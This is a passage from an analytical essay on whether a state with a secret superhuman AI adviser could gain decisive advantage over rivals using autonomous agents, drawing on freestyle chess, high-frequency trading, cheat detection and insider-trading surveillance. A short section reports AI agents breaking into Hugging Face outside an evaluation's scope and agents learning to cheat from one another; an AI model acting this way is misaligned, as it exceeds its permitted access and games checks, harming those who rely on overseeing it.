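Still, the assumption requires only a comparable strategy, not an identical one. The government could disconnect its most important computers instead of defending them second by second. A superhuman adviser should be good at finding such substitutes. An actor with such an adviser also has better advice than its rivals, so it may not need to copy their strategies at all.

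### Human and computer chess teams

In advanced chess, which former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced in 1998, each player consulted a program but decided every move. Freestyle chess later allowed any combination of people and programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of humans and machines consistently took first place in eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although the programs were already superhuman. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a good process did better than both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

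Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* only partly supports this. Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from those tournaments and a similar number by computers alone. The freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices, but did slightly worse than the computers on two measures of average error.

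The human advantage was small by 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of that tournament's 29 rounds. In 96 games against programs playing alone, the human-machine teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5, or 56%. If the two sides had been equally good, a gap that large in wins would have arisen by chance about one time in ten. The teams also played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the games. If they had played White in only half, their score would have been about 54%.

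Nickel, who directed the tournament, credits the teams with better long-term plans, skilful use of several programs at once and an ability to target a known program's weaknesses. But operating the programs took time, and people made mistakes. One player missed a winning attack because he trusted programs that rated the position as a draw. The human-machine team Intagrand won the tournament in April 2014, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

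In 2017 a program called Zor won a similar tournament, and the best human-machine team came third. Ozymandias and Steamhammer discuss the event on a chess forum in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. A table that Ozymandias compiled late in the tournament gives Zor 11.5 points from 20 games and three human-machine teams 11 each. About 89% of games were draws, compared with about 67% in 2014. Ozymandias had corrected some results for blunders, most of them mouse slips, so the table may understate how much human involvement hurt results.

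Gwern dates the change to around 2007, when wins increasingly came from human errors that the opposing program could exploit. The 2014 results suggest this date is several years too early, at least for the best teams. Barak and Edelman add that no major advanced chess tournament seems to have taken place since AlphaZero's release, presumably because the human partner would contribute nothing.

More time per move hasn't restored the advantage. Correspondence players have days for each move and may use programs. In the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that the winner of the fifth championship, decades earlier, had 12 more wins than losses. When everyone uses excellent programs,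 players have little chance to outplay each other. None of these tournaments tested the situation of an advice-only actor, whose rivals would have much worse programs than its own.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to test whether a weak partner still helps. They paired Maia, the program that imitates human players, with versions of Leela, and a "manager" chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. When the partners were about equally strong, they scored 40% and 35% alone against a common opponent, and 54% together under a manager trained on the results of games. With much stronger versions of Leela and stronger opponents, none of the practical managers did better than Leela alone.

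A manager that could foresee the opponent's actual replies still did much better than Leela alone, and it chose Maia's moves only occasionally. So Maia, the weaker player, did have some valuable moves, but nobody without such foresight could tell which they were. This suggests that a minister with a superhuman adviser would occasionally be right to overrule it, but would find it very hard to know when. The same may be true outside chess. Gu and colleagues report that CICERO beat Diplomacy players it was also advising, but this is only weak evidence.

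### Trading, air combat and hacking

Some contests end before a person can act. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examines two investments that track the same American share index. When the price of one moved first, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, so even someone with perfect advice would act too late. But placing an order an hour late hardly matters to an investor who holds shares for a year.

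Close-range air combat is also too fast for advice. In August 2020 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program had exact information about its opponent's position and made head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid, so a real fight might have gone differently. In 2023 a program flew a modified F-16 against a human pilot in another aircraft, but DARPA did not announce a winner. The human pilots had no superhuman adviser, but they probably could not have listened to one in the middle of a turn.

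An advice-only actor would do better to avoid such fights. Its adviser might recommend longer-range missiles, or an attack on the rival's airfields before its aircraft take off. A missile that follows fixed guidance rules is an ordinary tool, so the actor could still use one that reacts faster than any pilot.

Autonomous systems have become much better at hacking. Mayhem, a program that found and repaired software flaws without human help, came last in a contest against human teams in August 2016. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, autonomous systems found 54 and repaired 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, taking about 45 minutes per task on average. Real organisations take much longer, but that time includes testing the repair and installing it on working systems, which the contest left out. Even so, a defender that can let agents handle every step,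 from finding the flaw to installing the repair, has an advantage over one that waits for staff.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack shows that agents can defeat a real company's defences, but not that they are better attackers than well-advised people, who could prepare a program in advance and choose when to run it. Defence is harder than attack for an advice-only actor, because the attacker chooses the moment and the human defenders may have to respond at night to something they have never seen.

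### When agents fail

The break-in was not part of the evaluation. METR, which tests AI models, published an investigation of it in August 2026. A government whose agents behaved like this in wartime might find that they had attacked a neutral country.

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, as Sumer Vaid found with cheating in experiments in November 2026. An owner who checks a few agents and finds them honest may therefore learn little about how the rest will behave later.

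Failures have to cause very long delays to cancel out a large advantage in speed. Suppose agents can finish a project in 20 days of work and advised people need 600. If the agents have a 5% chance of causing an incident on each day of work, they will cause one incident on average. If each incident stops all work for 60 days, the agents will still finish in about 80 days on average. They would lose their average advantage only if each incident stopped work for 580 days.

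Some failures of autonomous systems could be ruinous. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software lost Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm never recovered as an independent company. Agents that share the same model may also share the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it can disable many of them at once. People make mistakes too, but a large group of officials is unlikely to make the same one at the same time. A superhuman adviser would be well suited to looking for flaws that the agents share.

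### How much better the adviser has to be

At the speeds in the earlier example, 1,440 computer steps a day for an agent and 48 for advised officials, the adviser would have to find a route with only a thirtieth as many steps to keep up. When physical work takes most of the time, a slightly better plan is enough:

| Project | Agents (days) | Advised people (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 computer steps on both sides | 21 | 625 |
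| Agents take 30,000 computer steps, advised people take 1,000 | 21 | 21 |
| 100 decisions, each followed by three days of physical work | 300 | 302 |
| As above, but the adviser's plan avoids ten of the 100 rounds | 300 | 272 |

A thirtyfold shortcut is possible when a project has a clever solution, such as using buoys that are already in the ocean. It is much less likely when the work is many separate small jobs, such as watching 10,000 computers for intruders. In shipbuilding or drug testing, the agents' speed saves only two days in the example, and the better design wins easily. Negotiations between governments are probably also slow contests, since the other side's ministers need time to decide too.

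When a chance to act lasts only seconds, no improvement in advice can make up for the time a person takes to act on it. The advice-only actor can only prepare in advance or prevent the contest. Each side would presumably try to choose the kind of contest that favours it. A rival with autonomous agents would attack networks or send drones, while the advice-only actor would try to keep its shipyards and laboratories running until its better designs were ready. It could isolate the computers at these sites from the internet, but the sites would still need deliveries, electricity and staff who could reach work.

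A rival with autonomous agents doesn't need to win the slow contests to prevent domination. If its agents can reliably do unacceptable damage in a fast contest, it can threaten to use them no matter how good the other side's submarines are. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the advice-only actor would have to remove that threat from every such rival, using people who act more slowly than the agents they are trying to stop.

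## Whether a hidden adviser can be detected

An advice-only actor whose rivals have autonomous agents has good reason to keep its adviser secret, because rivals who see no danger won't prepare for it. But the adviser is useful only if it makes its holder unusually successful, and unusual success is evidence that the holder has something its rivals lack. A government has to use its adviser to gain anything from it, but following it on everything might reveal the adviser before the government was strong enough to dominate anyone.

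Chess players who secretly consult a program face the same trade-off. Researchers have estimated how much a little help improves their results and how much help it takes to get caught.

### What a few moves are worth

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of the chess program Stockfish play each other at a reduced rating of 1500, typical of a person somewhat past the beginner stage. A few times per game, a full-strength copy rated 3190 chose White's move. Each average score came from a million games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

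White scored 0.515 without help and 0.585 with help on five randomly chosen moves. Help on one well-chosen move raised the score to 0.705, and help on two raised it to 0.822. To choose these moves, the program estimated how much a strong move would improve the final result if both sides then went back to their usual play, and compared this with the expected gain from waiting. With help on four moves, chosen by a simpler rule, White scored 0.907.

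People would probably gain less. Keren found that human players of similar strength were worse at turning an advantage into a win and suggested subtracting about 0.08 from the scores. One good move would then be worth about a tenth of a point per game instead of nearly a fifth.

A government could likewise follow its adviser on a few decisions and make the rest as usual. It would still have to tell the adviser about every decision, because the strong program in these games watched every move to pick one or two.

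### How evidence builds up

*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) simulates a test that looks for help at suspicious moments. Honest players tend to play worse when the position becomes difficult, whereas cheats who consult a program at those moments play better just afterwards.

The test is sequential, so investigators can update it after every game and stop whenever they like. The score starts at 1. A game as odd as the strangest 1 in 1,000 honest games multiplies it by about 18, and a typical honest game multiplies it by about 0.64. Because honest games don't raise the score on average, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

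To limit false alarms to a rate α, investigators wait for the score to reach 1/α. If a cheat's games raise the natural logarithm of the score by c on average, the median time to detection is about

log(1/α) / c

games. For a blatant cheat, c was 0.313, so with α at 1% the formula gives 4.605/0.313, or 14.7 games. The median in the simulation was 14. For a more moderate cheat, c was only 0.029 and the formula gives 158 games, yet the test caught 46% of such cheats within 60. When c is small, a couple of very odd games can decide the matter early, so the formula is only a rough guide.

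Turk and Polson then varied how many of a player's 40 moves per game came from a program. Across 40 games, the test caught almost no players who took help on five moves or fewer per game. It caught 15% of those who took help on eight moves, 79% at 12 moves and all of them at 20. The test would probably have missed Keren's players, who had help on one to four moves, although Turk and Polson used artificial data rather than real games.

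Their results could still have given them away. Suppose investigators know that a player should score 0.515 and run a sequential test for a particular higher score. If we ignore draws and treat each score as a chance of winning, the formula gives these detection times:

| Moves of help per game | Average score | Games until the results give the player away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | 62 |
| 2 | 0.822 | 22 |
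| 4 | 0.907 | 13 |

So even if a player hides the help, investigators can still see that the player is winning. However, they rarely know exactly how well a player should do, and someone who has simply practised will also beat expectations.

Impressive results can also lead to false accusations. In 2023 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online games, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that the score was too unlikely to be honest. Chess.com investigated and found no cheating. Turk and Polson cite a later analysis that put the probability that Nakamura was innocent at about 99.6%.

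One test may catch cheats that another misses. Turk and Polson simulated players whose best moves came in the hardest positions but whose average accuracy exactly matched an honest player's. The standard method, which counts how often a player chooses the move the program ranks first, couldn't distinguish them from honest players at all. The test based on timing caught 61% of them within 40 games. The standard method did far better than the timing test at detecting players who took a little help on every move. A government trying to look ordinary would have to pass every test its rivals might use, probably without knowing what those tests were.

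### From chess to world politics

Rivals would have far less evidence than chess investigators. Suppose a government makes four decisions a year that outsiders can judge, and each provides as much evidence as one game by the blatant cheat. The rivals would need 14.7/4, or about 3.7 years. In practice they would need longer, because nobody can say with confidence how good a treaty is, whereas a program can judge a chess move in seconds. They would also see few of the government's decisions. A navy might follow a thousand technical suggestions while building a sensor, and its rivals would see at most the sensor.

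A single event can provide much stronger evidence than a chess game, though. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a government has a superhuman adviser. If the government then has a series of diplomatic successes that are 100 times as likely with an adviser as without one, that chance rises to only about 9%. If it instead reveals a weapon that is 1,000 times as likely with an adviser, the chance rises to about 50%. A rival would probably suspect a leading AI state more than this to begin with, so weaker evidence would be enough to raise the chance to the same level.

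The holder can also provide a false explanation. During the Second World War, before attacking an enemy convoy, Britain often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen nearby, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft rather than suspect that Britain was reading its coded messages. A superhuman adviser could presumably invent excellent cover stories, but people would have to act them out.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, recognised that codebreakers, spies and new weapons all present this problem, since using them risks revealing them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to secret ways into a rival's computers. They call the chance that such a resource will still work next year its stealth (S) if the holder uses it now and its persistence (P) if the holder doesn't. The holder waits until the stakes reach some threshold. The value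 of this policy is

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

where p is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

In their example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is only 10%, the holder should use the resource immediately, whatever the stakes. If persistence is 100%, it should wait for a 4 or higher. Suppose instead that the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, to reflect that the biggest crises matter far more than ordinary ones. By the same formula, a holder with 100% persistence should wait for 16 or 32.

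A superhuman adviser gives its holder an advantage only while the holder's lead over rivals lasts. A holder that expects a short lead should therefore use its adviser early and often, but this is also the policy most likely to expose the adviser. A holder with a long lead can save the adviser for rare occasions, but such occasional use won't be enough to prepare for dominance if the preparation takes years of advice.

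Secrecy can also make an operation less effective. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, changed their speed in short bursts to damage them instead of destroying them, and hid the changes from the operators. It went undetected for 17 months but disabled only about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran by about six months.

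### What surveillance of traders has found

Financial regulators have long tried to infer secret knowledge from suspiciously successful trades. *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) uses data on 453 American prosecutions and a statistical model to estimate how many cases the authorities missed. It estimates that insiders trade illegally before about one in five mergers and acquisitions, and that the authorities detect and prosecute only about 15% of insider trading. Unusual price rises and trading volumes made detection more likely.

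If each use of an adviser also had a 15% chance of exposing it, four uses would expose it 48% of the time and ten uses 80% of the time. The true rate for a government could be higher, because a rival's intelligence service can act on a suspicion, while a regulator needs evidence that will stand up in court. It could also be lower, because a regulator can examine every trade, and no intelligence service has such a complete record of another government's decisions.

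Insiders become more careful when they expect to be watched. In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta examined 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. While a prosecutor known for pursuing insider traders was in office in New York, insiders in his district traded less aggressively and saved their trades for more valuable tips. All the traders in the sample had been investigated, so those who escaped notice may have been even more careful.

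Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a case closer to war. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched two years of bets on the site Polymarket for signs of inside knowledge, such as unusually large bets placed shortly before an event. They flagged 210,718 trader-market pairs, and the traders won 69.9% of the time. Profit was one of the signs they searched for, so part of that success rate comes from how they chose the cases. They acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidence and their method misses traders who deliberately keep their bets small.

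Secret information is also hard to distinguish from skill. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They classed 3.14% of the accounts, or about 54,000, as informed, but identified only 1,950 as possibly trading on nonpublic information. A rival that studied successful governments for signs of a hidden adviser would likewise find many that were just well run.

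Even a correct suspicion can come too late. Six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of an attack. Prosecutions are much slower. A study of trading before American takeovers, reported in The Conversation, found that the regulator took a little over two years, on average, to prosecute.

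### Staff, computers and purchases

Rivals can look for the adviser itself as well as infer its existence from success. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that intelligence agencies could find secret AI projects by tracking recruitment and AI chip rentals, interviewing researchers and offering whistleblowers a safe way to talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre also depends on operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, any of whom might notice something.

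As in the earlier example of a secret plan, if 100 people know about the adviser and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of exposure is about 63% within a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), 40% over a six-month lead and 95% over three years. A project with 3,000 people working for ten months, like the earlier factory support teams, would have at least even odds of staying secret only if each person's chance of leaking were no more than about 1 in 3,600 a year.

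Nobody has measured this rate for a secret AI project, but Patel and Putniņš found that insider trading was more likely when a merger involved more financial advisers, which fits the idea that secrets leak more often when more people know them. If the holder divides the work so that most staff don't know who designed it, those staff could reveal the project but not the adviser.

An insider can expose a secret without meaning to. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged a soldier who had helped plan the secret operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he had signed agreements to protect classified information but placed about 13 bets on Polymarket and made roughly $410,000. Reports of unusual trading appeared in the press and on social media only after the operation.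 If the allegations are true, anyone who had understood the bets in time would have had several days' warning.

It is easier to find computers than to work out what they are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 advanced AI chips, and smaller sites may go undetected. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the other 4.5 million are more than enough for a hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring power grids as well, but notes that a secret site might generate its own electricity.

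A holder could run the adviser in a well-known data centre, among ordinary commercial systems, so it might not need a hidden site. Answering a few officials' questions might also take far less computing power than serving millions of customers. A rival would need a spy or a way into the network to learn what the machines were doing. A spy with enough access might also steal the adviser, and the holder could lose its lead without knowing that anyone had discovered the secret.

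Rivals may find it easier to detect purchases for the adviser's projects than to detect the adviser itself. A government that wants thousands of seabed sensors has to order cable, hire ships and train crews. Its rivals can respond to the sensor network without knowing who designed it.

### Whether discovery would come too late

Spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, revealed it to the Soviet Union years before it succeeded. The Soviet Union still didn't test a bomb of its own until 1949, four years after the United States. Learning about a project early doesn't guarantee that a rival can copy it in time. But rivals who only want to avoid being dominated can often do something quicker, such as sending submarines to sea, sabotaging a factory or forming an alliance.

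Suppose the fastest version of the submarine project takes 30 months and rivals notice it after 15. If they need another six months to agree on what it means, they have nine months left to respond. That is probably enough time to change where their submarines patrol or to cut some cables, but not to build a new class of submarine. A cyberattack that is ready days after the adviser designs it might give them no warning.

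The holder needs to keep its secret only until rivals can no longer counter what it has built. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes how states weigh the political advantage of revealing a secret capability against the military advantage of hiding it. A government can't intimidate anyone with a weapon they don't know about, so a holder that wants obedience without war has to reveal its strength eventually.

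Dominance is harder to pursue in secret because it takes more than one such capability. To disarm several nuclear powers, the holder might need to find their submarines, track their mobile launchers, disrupt their communications and build a missile defence. If each project has an independent 70% chance of staying secret until it is ready, the chance that all four do is only 24%. Rivals who discovered one project would also look harder for the others.

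A single surprise attack designed by a hidden adviser could therefore plausibly succeed before anyone suspected the adviser existed. A campaign large enough to dominate every rival would probably attract attention while there was still time to respond, unless it relied mostly on software. The holder's best chance of hiding such a campaign might be to make it look like ordinary rearmament, which states routinely carry out in the open. Rivals could then see most of the ships and factories without realising what those assets could do together.
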